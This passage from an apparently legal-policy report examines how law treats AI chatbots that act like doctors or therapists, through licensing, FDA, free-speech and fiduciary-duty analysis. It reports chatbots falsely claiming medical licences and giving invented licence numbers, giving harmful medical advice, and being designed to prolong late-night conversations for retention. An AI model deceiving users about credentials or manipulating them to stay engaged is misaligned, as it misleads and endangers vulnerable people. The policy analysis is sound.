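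The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed that it had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave him an invalid licence number.

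The state relies on a section of its Medical Practice Act, 63 P.S. § 422.38, that bars anyone from practising medicine, or attempting to offer to practise it, without a licence. The medical board can ask a court to stop the practice without showing that anyone has been injured, which makes this one of the few mechanisms that can work before a user is hurt. The state argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully when it lets a character pose as a licensed doctor in conversations with the public.

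Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said it wanted a preliminary injunction and an order to stop such chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice. No court appears to have ruled on the request by early December 2026. The company's bankruptcy in October does not necessarily end the case, because the automatic halt to lawsuits that bankruptcy triggers has an exception for governments enforcing public-safety rules.

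Character.AI could argue that Emilie is fictional, like a doctor played by an actor, and that it tells users its characters are not real. But actors do not ask audience members about their symptoms and then give them a licence number. The company could also argue that a user created Emilie, but even if a user wrote the description, the company's model produced the number.

*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. On some of these sites, the reporter had to write the doctor's description, which makes the result less surprising. Someone who has just made up a doctor is also less likely to believe the licence is real than someone who finds Emilie through a search.

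An injunction against Character Technologies would not bind those other companies. If it covered only false credentials, the company could comply by blocking any message in which a character claims a licence. Emilie could keep discussing a user's depression without claiming to be a doctor. An order that also covered medical advice would still allow a good deal of comforting talk.

### Claims that ChatGPT practises medicine

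Two suits filed against OpenAI in 2026 raise the question of whether a company can practise medicine when its chatbot is sold as a general-purpose tool. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy. They say ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes the other suit, in which a man says ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment. No court appears to have decided either claim.

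These claimants have some support in California law, which makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a licence, whether or not the person claims to be a doctor. A schedule for one patient's medicine resembles a prescription much more closely than an encyclopedia article about epilepsy does.

Courts have made a similar distinction in disputes over the unlicensed practice of law. In 1967 New York's highest court let a man who was not a lawyer go on selling a book of forms and instructions for avoiding probate, because the book advised the general public rather than a particular reader. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and then filled in legal documents for them, had engaged in unlicensed practice by selling it. Within months the Texas legislature exempted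 such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside.

A chatbot's advice is far more personal than Quicken's, so the comparison favors the claimants. But many people like cheap professional advice from software, and a legislature that wants to protect it can exempt software that carries a disclaimer, as the Texas legislature did.

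A breach of licensing law does not automatically entitle an injured person to damages, because prosecutors and licensing boards usually enforce these laws. In 1926 New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not evidence of negligence, and that a woman who became paralysed after the chiropractor treated her had to prove the treatment itself was careless. New York's legislature later changed the rule for people who practise medicine without authority, but an injured patient must still prove that the treatment caused the harm.

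Claimants can also sue for ordinary negligence over a chatbot's medical advice. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If he can show that OpenAI was careless and that the delay caused the injury, he has little need to prove that ChatGPT was practising medicine.

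### When nobody calls it therapy

Tennessee's law would apply to the company in the test case only if the company represented its product as a therapist, perhaps through the chatbot's own statements. A company may be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But if the chatbot in the test case never claimed to be a therapist, there is no false statement to attribute to the company.

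Nevada's ban would probably not apply either, because the company did not specifically program the chatbot to provide mental health care. The company is less clearly outside the Illinois definition, because a chatbot that helps someone through a divorce may well improve their mental health. But the act covers services "provided to" improve mental health, which suggests that the company's purpose matters. It also exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, though it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as self-help material. To fine the company, Illinois would probably have to show more than that a user felt better after using the chatbot.

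Legislators have a good reason to look at claims and purposes. Friends, priests and hairdressers also comfort people in distress, often with the same words a therapist would use, and a rule based only on the effect of a conversation would make all of them unlicensed therapists. A rule based on claims also covers most of the human cases it needs to, because unlicensed therapists have to advertise to find patients, and a hairdresser who comforts customers reaches a limited number of people. But a general-purpose chatbot can have more than a million suicidal users a week without making any therapeutic claim.

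Rules based on purpose also give companies a reason to relabel their products. After Illinois passed its law, Earkick began to describe its app as a chatbot for self-care. The maker of Ash, a therapy app, stopped serving users in the state and complained that unregulated chatbots remained free to cause harm. People in Illinois could still use ChatGPT to talk about depression.

Regulators might also punish developers for safety training. OpenAI consulted clinicians on how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, and trained it accordingly. Someone could cite that training as evidence that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT for mental health care. A company worried about this might train its chatbot less well. Legislatures could prevent this by specifying that safety training does not by itself turn a product into therapy.

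A law could instead base a company's duties on what it knows about how people use its chatbot. For example, the law could require independent tests of how the chatbot responds to users in crisis once the company's own data showed that more than a set number of people confided in it each week. The company in the test case would then have had duties before the user wrote the last message, even though nobody had called the product therapy. Such a law would be closer to some companion-chatbot statutes than to therapist licensing.

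### The Food and Drug Administration's definition of a device

The same difficulty arises in federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker *intends* it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. For example, an ordinary wooden craft stick is a medical device if a company sells it for holding down patients' tongues.

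If the FDA treated a chatbot as a new kind of device, its maker would normally have to show that it was reasonably safe and effective before selling it. The maker would also have to report deaths and serious injuries that the chatbot may have caused or contributed to. Neither duty applies to any general-purpose chatbot. Both would fill gaps in the evidence about chatbots and suicide.

The FDA looks for *objective* intent, which it can infer from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from advertisements, so a disclaimer is not conclusive. But evidence of how customers use a product rarely settles the matter. In 1980 a federal appeals court declined to force the FDA to regulate cigarettes as drugs. It accepted that customers' purposes could show that a maker intended its product as a drug, but only if nearly all of them used it as one. Pew found that 20% of American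 chatbot users had ever sought emotional support or advice from one, far short of that standard. A product that a billion people use for many different purposes may never meet it.

Congress has also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. Under FDA guidance updated in January 2026, makers of low-risk products for relaxation or stress management generally do not need the agency's permission. A company can therefore advertise a chatbot for "stress" much more easily than one for "anxiety disorder", although the same people may use both.

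The FDA considered mental-health chatbots most directly in November 2025, when it asked an advisory committee how to evaluate devices that use generative AI to treat psychiatric conditions. It had not yet authorised any such device. Its main example was a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The committee discussed how such a device should detect suicidal thoughts and when a human should step in. These are also the right questions for the test case, but the committee cannot impose its answers there because the product is not a medical device.

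Regulation of this kind can also drive out the more careful developers. Woebot, whose scripted chatbot had reduced symptoms of depression in a trial, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Companies that made no medical claims did not have to bear that cost.

### The free-speech objection

Therapy consists mostly of talk, so laws about therapy may conflict with the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law aimed at pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. Licensed centres had to post a notice about free or cheap services from the state, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The court held, by five votes to four, that both requirements were probably unconstitutional.

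California argued that the licensed centres' speech deserved less protection because it was *professional speech*. The court refused to recognise that category, but it accepted two narrower exceptions. The first is for laws that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts in their advertising. The second is for laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally, such as the requirement that surgeons explain an operation's risks, which exists because cutting a patient without consent would be an assault.

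The notice for unlicensed centres failed even under the more lenient test for factual disclosures. California had not shown that people mistook the centres for licensed clinics, and it required the notice on advertisements in as many as 13 languages. States have a better case for requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not therapists, because Pennsylvania's investigator has a record of a chatbot claiming a false licence, and a short on-screen message is a lighter burden. But a notice so long or frequent that it interrupted every conversation might also fail.

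In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to therapy. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and could fine them or take away their licences if they did. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who practises only talk therapy, argued that the ban violated her freedom of speech. On 31 March 2026, the court ruled eight to one that the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough.

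Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that talk does not become conduct just because a state calls it treatment. Colorado let counsellors support a client's identity but not help a client who wanted to change it. That made the law a restriction on *viewpoint*, the kind American courts distrust most. It would survive only if it passed *strict scrutiny*, which requires a state to prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test.

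Colorado had argued that states have always punished substandard care, including in talk therapy. Gorsuch replied that licensing laws have traditionally governed the qualifications people need, not the views they may express. Malpractice law also differs because a patient must prove that bad care caused an injury. Gorsuch also pointed out that American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder. Under Colorado's theory, a state could have punished counsellors at that time for affirming gay clients.

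Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought Colorado was regulating a harmful treatment and restricting speech only incidentally. She warned that licensing boards might lose their power to discipline therapists who harm patients with cruel or incompetent words. The majority did not settle how far that danger extends. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote that a law on therapists' speech that favoured no viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question".

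### What states can still regulate

States can almost certainly still require human therapists to have qualifications. After *Chiles*, a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence to consult patients in the state by video. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* explains that the court saw the rule as part of a centuries-old tradition and did not apply strict scrutiny. Patients can still sue for malpractice. It is less clear when a board can discipline a therapist for harmful advice that has not yet injured anyone.

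That uncertainty affects every proposal to regulate chatbots before they cause harm. Gorsuch treated the requirement to prove injury as one of the limits that keep malpractice law from suppressing too much speech. A board that could act against dangerous words before they hurt anyone would protect patients better but also have more power to punish unpopular views. *Chiles* therefore makes negligence suits look constitutionally safer than some measures that could prevent injuries.

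Among licensing rules for chatbots, those restricting the use of professional titles are the safest from a free-speech challenge. States have long punished fraud, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a company that falsely advertises its chatbot as a licensed psychologist has a weak free-speech defence. Role-play is a harder case, because a chatbot that plays a doctor in a story the user asked for is not deceiving anyone.

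AI-therapy bans are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that *Chiles* also undermines attempts to give AI-generated content less protection. Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech, and the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to assume that it is. Even if it is, Illinois and Vermont can argue that their laws apply whatever opinions the chatbot expresses and only require therapy to be conducted by a qualified person. An opponent would answer that a chatbot cannot earn the qualification, so the laws amount to a ban on one kind of conversation. Kagan's concurrence leaves room for the states' argument, but only two justices signed it.

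A law that forbade chatbots to encourage suicide would favour one viewpoint, so it may be harder to defend than it seems. In 2014, in the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's criminal bans on encouraging and advising suicide. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, including assistance given only in words. On that reasoning, a state could more easily punish a company whose chatbot gave a suicidal user instructions than one whose chatbot agreed that life was not worth living, though many clinicians would regard both replies as dangerous.

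JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features rather than content. This would reduce the constitutional risk but, like design-defect claims, would do less to reduce sycophancy.

### Protection from bad care and access to any care

Supporters of AI-therapy bans argue that patients cannot easily judge the care they get, which is why therapists are licensed in the first place. Cheap AI therapy may also discourage governments and insurers from paying for human therapists, so that patients who cannot afford one themselves end up with software.

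Opponents reply that many people would otherwise get no care. More than a third of Americans live in areas the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals. In a Sentio University survey summarised by Legal Examiner, 90% gave accessibility and 70% affordability as a main reason for using AI as a therapist, and 63% said their mental health had improved. The reported improvement is weak evidence of benefit because respondents had chosen to use chatbots and judged the results themselves. Their reasons for using AI are more credible, and are consistent with KFF's finding of higher use among uninsured people.

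In its trial, Therabot outperformed a waiting list, which is the realistic comparison for someone who faces a long wait for therapy or cannot pay for it. A state that wanted to expand access could require staff to supervise the conversations, as they did in that trial, though this would somewhat raise the price and reduce privacy.

Rules that stop chatbots from claiming a professional title or licence take little away from users, who can still choose a chatbot and will have a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. A ban that mainly removes products built for treatment is harder to justify, because the makers of those products have the most reason to run clinical trials and hire clinicians. Distressed users can meanwhile keep talking to general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested in this way.

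Conditional permission would fit the evidence better. A state could let a company sell a treatment chatbot after an independent trial if the company reported serious incidents and had clinicians available for emergencies. Vermont's exemption for approved studies would allow a trial like Therabot's. But even after a successful trial, the company could not sell the chatbot in Vermont unless a mental health professional provided the service, and participants without a therapist would lose access to it when the study ended.

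## Fiduciary duty and conflicts of interest

Ordinary negligence law allows a chatbot company to design its product to serve the company first, as long as it takes reasonable care. A fiduciary's duty of loyalty would prohibit such a design.

### What loyalty adds to care

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which the trustee also profits. The trustee has broken the duty of loyalty even if the trust gains. Judges forbid the conflict itself instead of trying to determine the motive, because nobody can reliably tell how far a private interest has swayed a decision, sometimes not even the person who made it. In a 1928 opinion that Solove quotes for TeachPrivacy, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee is held to "something stricter than the morals of the market place".

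The remedies differ too. A negligence award is based on the claimant's loss, but a court can also make a disloyal fiduciary hand over any profit from the breach. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up all the profits from a book because he had broken his promise to show it to the agency before publishing it. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no secrets.

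Suppose a chatbot company uses a disloyal feature to earn $2 a year from each of 5 million users, none of whom can prove a loss. A negligence claim would fail, but if the company were a fiduciary, a court could order it to give up the $10 million. One user would have little reason to sue over $2, so the remedy would depend on a class action or a public official. Federal courts also require claimants to show that they have something at stake. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to let two retirees sue over alleged disloyalty in running their pension plan, because they would receive the same fixed payments whether they won or lost. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous.

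### How a relationship becomes fiduciary

Some relationships are fiduciary by legal category, so a trustee or a lawyer owes the duty as soon as the relationship begins. Others become fiduciary when one person gives an *undertaking*, an express or implied commitment to act in another's interest, and the other person reasonably relies on it. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that an accountant had become a client's fiduciary in this way. The accountant had won the client's trust, posed as an expert on investments and steered the client into tax shelters that failed.

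Power over someone does not by itself create a fiduciary duty. As Lange notes, employers control much of their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries. A bank usually knows far more about a loan than the borrower does, but courts seldom treat it as the borrower's fiduciary. Chatbot developers belong to no existing category of fiduciary, so they could owe the duty only if a legislature imposed it or if a court found an undertaking and reliance in the facts of a case.

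### From information fiduciaries to chatbots

The idea of applying fiduciary duty to technology companies is older than chatbots like ChatGPT. TeachPrivacy traces it to the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr, who suggested in 2001 that some online services already had a fiduciary relationship with their users. Solove applied it to companies that collect personal data in 2004. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made it widely known in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016).

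Balkin reasoned that people tell doctors and lawyers sensitive things because they need help, and that they cannot check what happens to the information. The law therefore forbids these professionals to use it against their patients and clients. Online companies also collect sensitive information, invite people to trust them and are hard to monitor. Balkin would give them narrower duties than a doctor's. A search company could not use information about its users to manipulate or betray them, but it would not have to look after their health.

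Balkin also argued that the First Amendment lets the government regulate information fiduciaries more than other speakers. That argument weakened in 2018, when the Supreme Court declined in *NIFLA* to recognise professional speech as a separate category. A rule about how a company handles data, or about who inside it sets product goals, is easier to defend because it regulates conduct.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* bases the duty on how developers design chatbots, not just on the data they hold. A company that makes its chatbot behave like a human adviser takes on some of an adviser's responsibilities. One likely objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. The paper answers that the duty would bind the companies, and that a hammer does not give personal advice on every part of its owner's life.

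Under this proposal, a chatbot that recommends small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders had funded the company behind it. If the conflict were serious enough, the chatbot could decline to answer. Disclosure takes little effort, but it can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

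### Lange's conditions and the four duties

Lange's account, which covers chatbots that people use over a long period, starts from three features of the relationship between developer and user. The developer continues to control things that matter to the user's welfare, such as the chatbot's behaviour and memory. Users cannot protect themselves against the developer's choices, because they cannot see the training data or the test results. And they rely on the developer more as they confide more and adapt the chatbot to themselves.

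The developer's undertaking makes the relationship fiduciary, and Lange argues that a developer can give this undertaking through design. A developer that builds a chatbot to be attentive, constant and concerned invites people to rely on it. According to Lange, this counts as an undertaking even if the terms of service disclaim it, because fiduciary law typically disregards such disclaimers.

Courts will probably need more than a chatbot's warm manner to find a fiduciary duty, since hotel receptionists are also attentive and don't owe guests one. A company's public promises may be better evidence. OpenAI has said it aims to put users' benefit before revenue, and an ordinary user could reasonably take that as a commitment.

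The strength of an undertaking depends on the product's purpose, how much personal disclosure it invites, and how long the developer expects people to use it. Lange thinks a general-purpose chatbot meets all three criteria if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal details. The test case would be a close one because the conversations lasted eight weeks and were about work at first. Once a relationship qualifies, all four duties apply, though they are less demanding for a productivity tool than for a companion chatbot.

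| Duty | What the developer owes the user | Measures Lange proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests, or a third party's, before the user's | Separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the chatbot treats users; have outsiders review training and testing; record the reasons for decisions; name the people accountable |
| Care | To make competent, informed decisions, and to find out what it needs to know | Monitor users as a group for slow harm; set alarm thresholds to suit users' interests; write down who must act on an alarm, and how; let independent reviewers check the monitoring and its claimed cost |
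| Good faith | To use its power to change the chatbot only for purposes that fit the relationship | Review major changes against what users have invested; demand stronger reasons for changes made for users' own good, and offer a choice; involve users where feasible; keep the reasons on file |
| Candour | To tell users the important facts, at the start and when something changes | Express only commitments that the company can keep; give notice and reasons before changes; let users keep their history; allow time to leave |

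The duty of care here goes further than in negligence. A developer that could detect a slow decline among its users and does not look for it has failed them, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Lange would not let a developer avoid this duty by building a system that cannot detect such patterns and then pleading privacy. A company that really chose the design to protect privacy has acted properly, so its records of why it chose the design matter. The drawback is that a company must watch its users more closely to meet the duty.

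The duty of candour applies after harm has occurred. Lange cites research on the companion chatbot Replika, whose users rated themselves closer to it than to their best human friend. After an unannounced update changed the chatbot's behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in an online community of users rose about fivefold.

Good faith is the most debatable of the four duties. Lange imagines a developer that makes its chatbot disagree with users more often because it thinks this is better for them. The developer announces the change and expects to lose business, so it has been candid and loyal. Lange still sees a breach, because users never authorised the company to decide what is good for them. Applied strictly, the duty would hinder companies that want to make their chatbots less sycophantic. Lange would let them offer the old behaviour as an option, but the people flattery harms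 most may be the ones who choose it. The duty seems sounder for changes to personality and memory than for correcting a known fault.

Lange presents these duties as ethical criteria for how developers should organise themselves, and does not claim that users can already sue over them.

### Whether to lengthen late-night conversations

Suppose engineers at the company in the test case make the chatbot end every reply after 11 p.m. with a question. In a trial, the average late-night conversation grows from 20 to 26 minutes, and the share of subscribers who cancel each month falls from 5% to 4.5%. With 2 million subscribers paying $20 a month, the company keeps 10,000 customers it would have lost that month, who pay $200,000 in fees the next month. The company must decide whether to keep the feature.

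Under negligence law, the company can keep the feature unless a careful company would expect it to injure people. Under a duty of loyalty, the company's reason for keeping it also matters. Both of the trial's results are *engagement metrics*, measures of how much or how long people use a product. Lange sees no conflict in training a chatbot on signs that users have benefited. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those signs, so relying on them is mainly a question of competence. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because that would reduce use. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

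Under fiduciary law, a fiduciary must *eliminate* a conflict of interest if possible. If not, the fiduciary must *neutralise* it so that it does not affect the decision. If that is also impossible, the fiduciary must *cease* the conflicted activity.

The company will have an interest in renewals as long as it sells subscriptions, but it could neutralise that interest by giving the decision to a team whose pay does not depend on retention and that never sees the cancellation figures. The team would ask users a month later about their sleep, their loneliness and how often they saw friends, and an outside reviewer would check the results. If the feature helped people, the company could keep it and the extra revenue, since the duty of loyalty does not forbid profit. If it left them worse off, the company would have to remove it. If the results were unclear, the company could not count the $200,000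 in the feature's favour. If executives could overrule the team to meet a sales target, the company would have to drop the feature without waiting for proof of harm.

Averages could mislead the team because the same question could harm the user at one time and help them at another. In the fifth week, it might keep them awake until 2 a.m. going over the divorce again, while on the last night it might keep them talking until the worst of the crisis had passed. The company could remove the automatic question and still train the chatbot to ask a suicidal person what has happened.

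This feature is easy to switch off. Lange thinks most conflicts in chatbots will be harder to neutralise, because the developer may train the model itself to increase engagement. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a model trained on retention data could favour longer conversations in every reply.

A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason to prolong conversations than one funded by advertising, since each extra message adds to its computing costs while the fee stays the same. But longer conversations can make people more likely to renew. Browning (2026) writes in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that longer conversations also give developers data for improving their models, and that some companion chatbots ask probing questions to keep people talking.

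Similar disputes have reached the courts. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a woman who says ChatGPT kept ending its replies with questions or suggestions after she repeatedly asked it to stop. Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* reports that the state's suit accuses OpenAI of building ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase engagement and subscription revenue. A coalition of states led by New York and California is also investigating how OpenAI handles engagement, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Under existing law, these claimants must show deception, a defect or carelessness, but if OpenAI were a fiduciary, evidence of the conflict of interest could be enough.

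OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits also measure engagement, and someone who comes back every night may be getting good help or may have stopped calling friends. That November, *The New York Times* reported that the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The goal does not prove that OpenAI made any decision against its users' interests, but Lange would want to know whether the staff given that goal also decided how ChatGPT behaved.

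### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising brings in a third party that pays for the user's attention. Developers have taken different positions on it.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the United States. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, that users could turn off personalised advertisements, and that it would not optimise for time spent. It also said it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health. In Lange's terms, OpenAI is trying to neutralise the conflict. But more conversation still creates more room for advertisements, so users depend on the company to keep advertising separate from answers, and they cannot inspect whether it does.

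Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, which a chatbot funded by advertising would have a reason to treat as a chance to sell something. The decision eliminates that conflict while it lasts, although Anthropic left itself room to reconsider. The company still has an interest in getting users to renew their subscriptions.

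Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It excludes some subjects, including health, religion and politics. This practice would be hard to reconcile with a fiduciary's duty of confidentiality, since Meta uses what people tell the assistant for the benefit of advertisers.

A ban on advertising beside "mental health" topics also depends on where the company draws the line. In the sixth week, the test-case user might ask how to split a pension in the divorce. The company could treat this as a financial question and show an advertisement for a divorce lawyer. The advertisement might be useful, but the company would be selling access to the user when they were easy to influence. A law specifically banning such advertising could settle the matter without any theory of loyalty. EPIC,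 a privacy group, and two other organisations have written a model bill that would stop companies from exploiting chatbot conversations for targeted advertising. Members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026, according to EPIC (2026).

### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen criticised Balkin's theory in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They wrote mainly about Facebook, but most of their argument also applies to chatbots.

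Critics first objected on grounds of company law. Most big American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The critics argued that if a company also had to be loyal to its users, its directors would face conflicting demands whenever users' interests and profits diverged. Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a director would not wrong shareholders by obeying a law that required loyalty to users. Balkin's argument is stronger, because investment advisory firms have shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients. But it applies only to a duty that the law imposes. A company that merely promises loyalty remains under pressure from investors, although directors of a public-benefit corporation have somewhat more freedom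 to resist it.

Khan and Pozen's point about business models is harder to answer. Doctors sometimes face conflicts of interest, but Facebook earns nearly all its money by capturing attention and selling access to it. They compared the company to a doctor whose income comes mainly from businesses that want to sell things to patients. To take loyalty seriously, a court would have to forbid most of what Facebook does. Otherwise, the duty would mean very little.

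Balkin accepted that companies would have to change how they make money, and thought some forms of advertising could survive. Lange avoids part of the problem by leaving out most digital platforms, and otherwise accepts that a company must stop an activity if it cannot neutralise the conflict of interest. The objection is much weaker for a chatbot funded by subscriptions, because the company can do well by selling something that is good for people, but it remains strong for one funded by advertising. In that case it is an argument for a stricter rule, though judges may be reluctant to shut down a popular service because of a word as general as "loyalty".

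Khan and Pozen also found the duty too vague to apply to billions of people with different interests. Balkin thinks courts and regulators can work out the details over time, as they have for other fiduciaries. Lange relies on procedures, such as separate teams and written reasons, and leaves open what a developer should do when its users' interests conflict. Scale alone does not rule out the duty, since the trustees of a large pension fund already serve both young workers who want growth and retirees who want security. But pension members all want money, and there is no agreement on what is best for a lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot every night. The duty is clear enough to forbid a developer from keeping that person awake to win renewals, but it gives much less guidance on how many hours of conversation are good for them.

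Their last worry was that a fiduciary duty might displace stronger measures, such as competition law or a ban on some kinds of advertising. This worry had some basis, because in 2016 Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, had suggested that companies could get relief from state privacy laws in return for accepting fiduciary duties. Balkin later insisted that the duty would work alongside other reforms. Lange agrees but warns that companies could use a few internal procedures to claim that they had complied. Legislators could still trade away other protections in exchange for the duty. So far, though, states have passed specific rules for chatbots but no duty of loyalty, so the duty has not displaced other measures.

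### Evidence from financial advisers

Financial advice offers some evidence of how a fiduciary duty affects a business that depends on sales. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) studies sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product. Brokers who sell them owe clients a fiduciary duty under the common law of some American states but not others. The paper compares sales in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where customers and economic conditions should be similar.

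The researchers found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 invested for ten years, a return of 3.25% instead of 3% leaves the customer about $3,300 better off. They concluded that the duty had this effect partly by improving the advice itself, and not only by raising costs and driving some firms out of business.

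The study shows that a duty of loyalty can matter even in a trade paid by commission. But a client's lawyer can compare annuity returns to show that a broker recommended a poor product when a better one was available, and a chatbot user has no similar measure for eight weeks of conversation. Clients can also complain about a particular broker, whereas chatbot users may never learn that the company tuned the chatbot for retention. The study therefore supports a duty of loyalty most strongly where outsiders can see the conflict of interest, as with paid recommendations.

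Financial advice also shows how hard it can be to extend fiduciary duty. In 2016 the US Labor Department tried to apply it to many more people who advise on retirement savings. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, partly because a salesperson does not necessarily have a relationship of trust and confidence with the buyer. A chatbot developer would likewise argue that selling a subscription does not necessarily create such a relationship.

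### Bills that would create a duty of loyalty

By early December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have imposed a fiduciary duty, or a general duty of loyalty, on a chatbot developer. North Carolina's legislators have tried most persistently. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) describes the state's Senate Bill 624, which would have imposed a duty of loyalty and required a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) criticised the bill as one of several sweeping measures and preferred narrower ones, such as requiring clear disclosure and involving licensed professionals in designing mental health chatbots.

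A newer bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), went to a Senate committee in May 2026. It would forbid companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. It defines those as the interests "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention". This definition covers which interests count but not what would best serve them.

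The North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) would have added a duty of loyalty to a separate bill on social media and AI. Senators set the amendment aside in June by 28 votes to 20, with every Republican present against it and every Democrat for it, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #572* (2026). Senator Burgin, the main sponsor of the May bill, voted to set it aside. The amendment also covered AI lessons in schools and paid posts by influencers, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators think about the duty of loyalty.

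The South Carolina General Assembly's *SC H5476*, a bill that failed in 2026, took a weaker approach. It would have forbidden companies to put their interests in material conflict with a user's "to the user's detriment", whereas a fiduciary can breach the ordinary duty of loyalty without harming anyone.

Narrower rules have had more success in state legislatures. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of state bills up to 23 June 2026, shows that Washington and Georgia enacted laws to protect minors from manipulative features. Tennessee made it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. A Virginia bill to limit emotional dependence among users of all ages passed the state senate but will have to wait until 2027. Some advocates now ask for something less than a duty of loyalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability*,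 published on 30 November 2026, calls for a duty of care.

If it became law, North Carolina's May bill would require the company in the test case to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and to put the user's psychological well-being before engagement or retention. This part of the bill covers chatbots designed for extended, human-like conversation as well as those sold for companionship, and it takes account of how people actually use them, so the company could not avoid it by calling its product a work tool. The company would have to look for signs of dependence during the eight weeks, and it could not keep the late-night question just to reduce cancellations. On the last night, it would have to respond promptly to the user's message and report the emergency, although the provision does not specify to whom.

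## Public-benefit corporations and who can enforce their purpose

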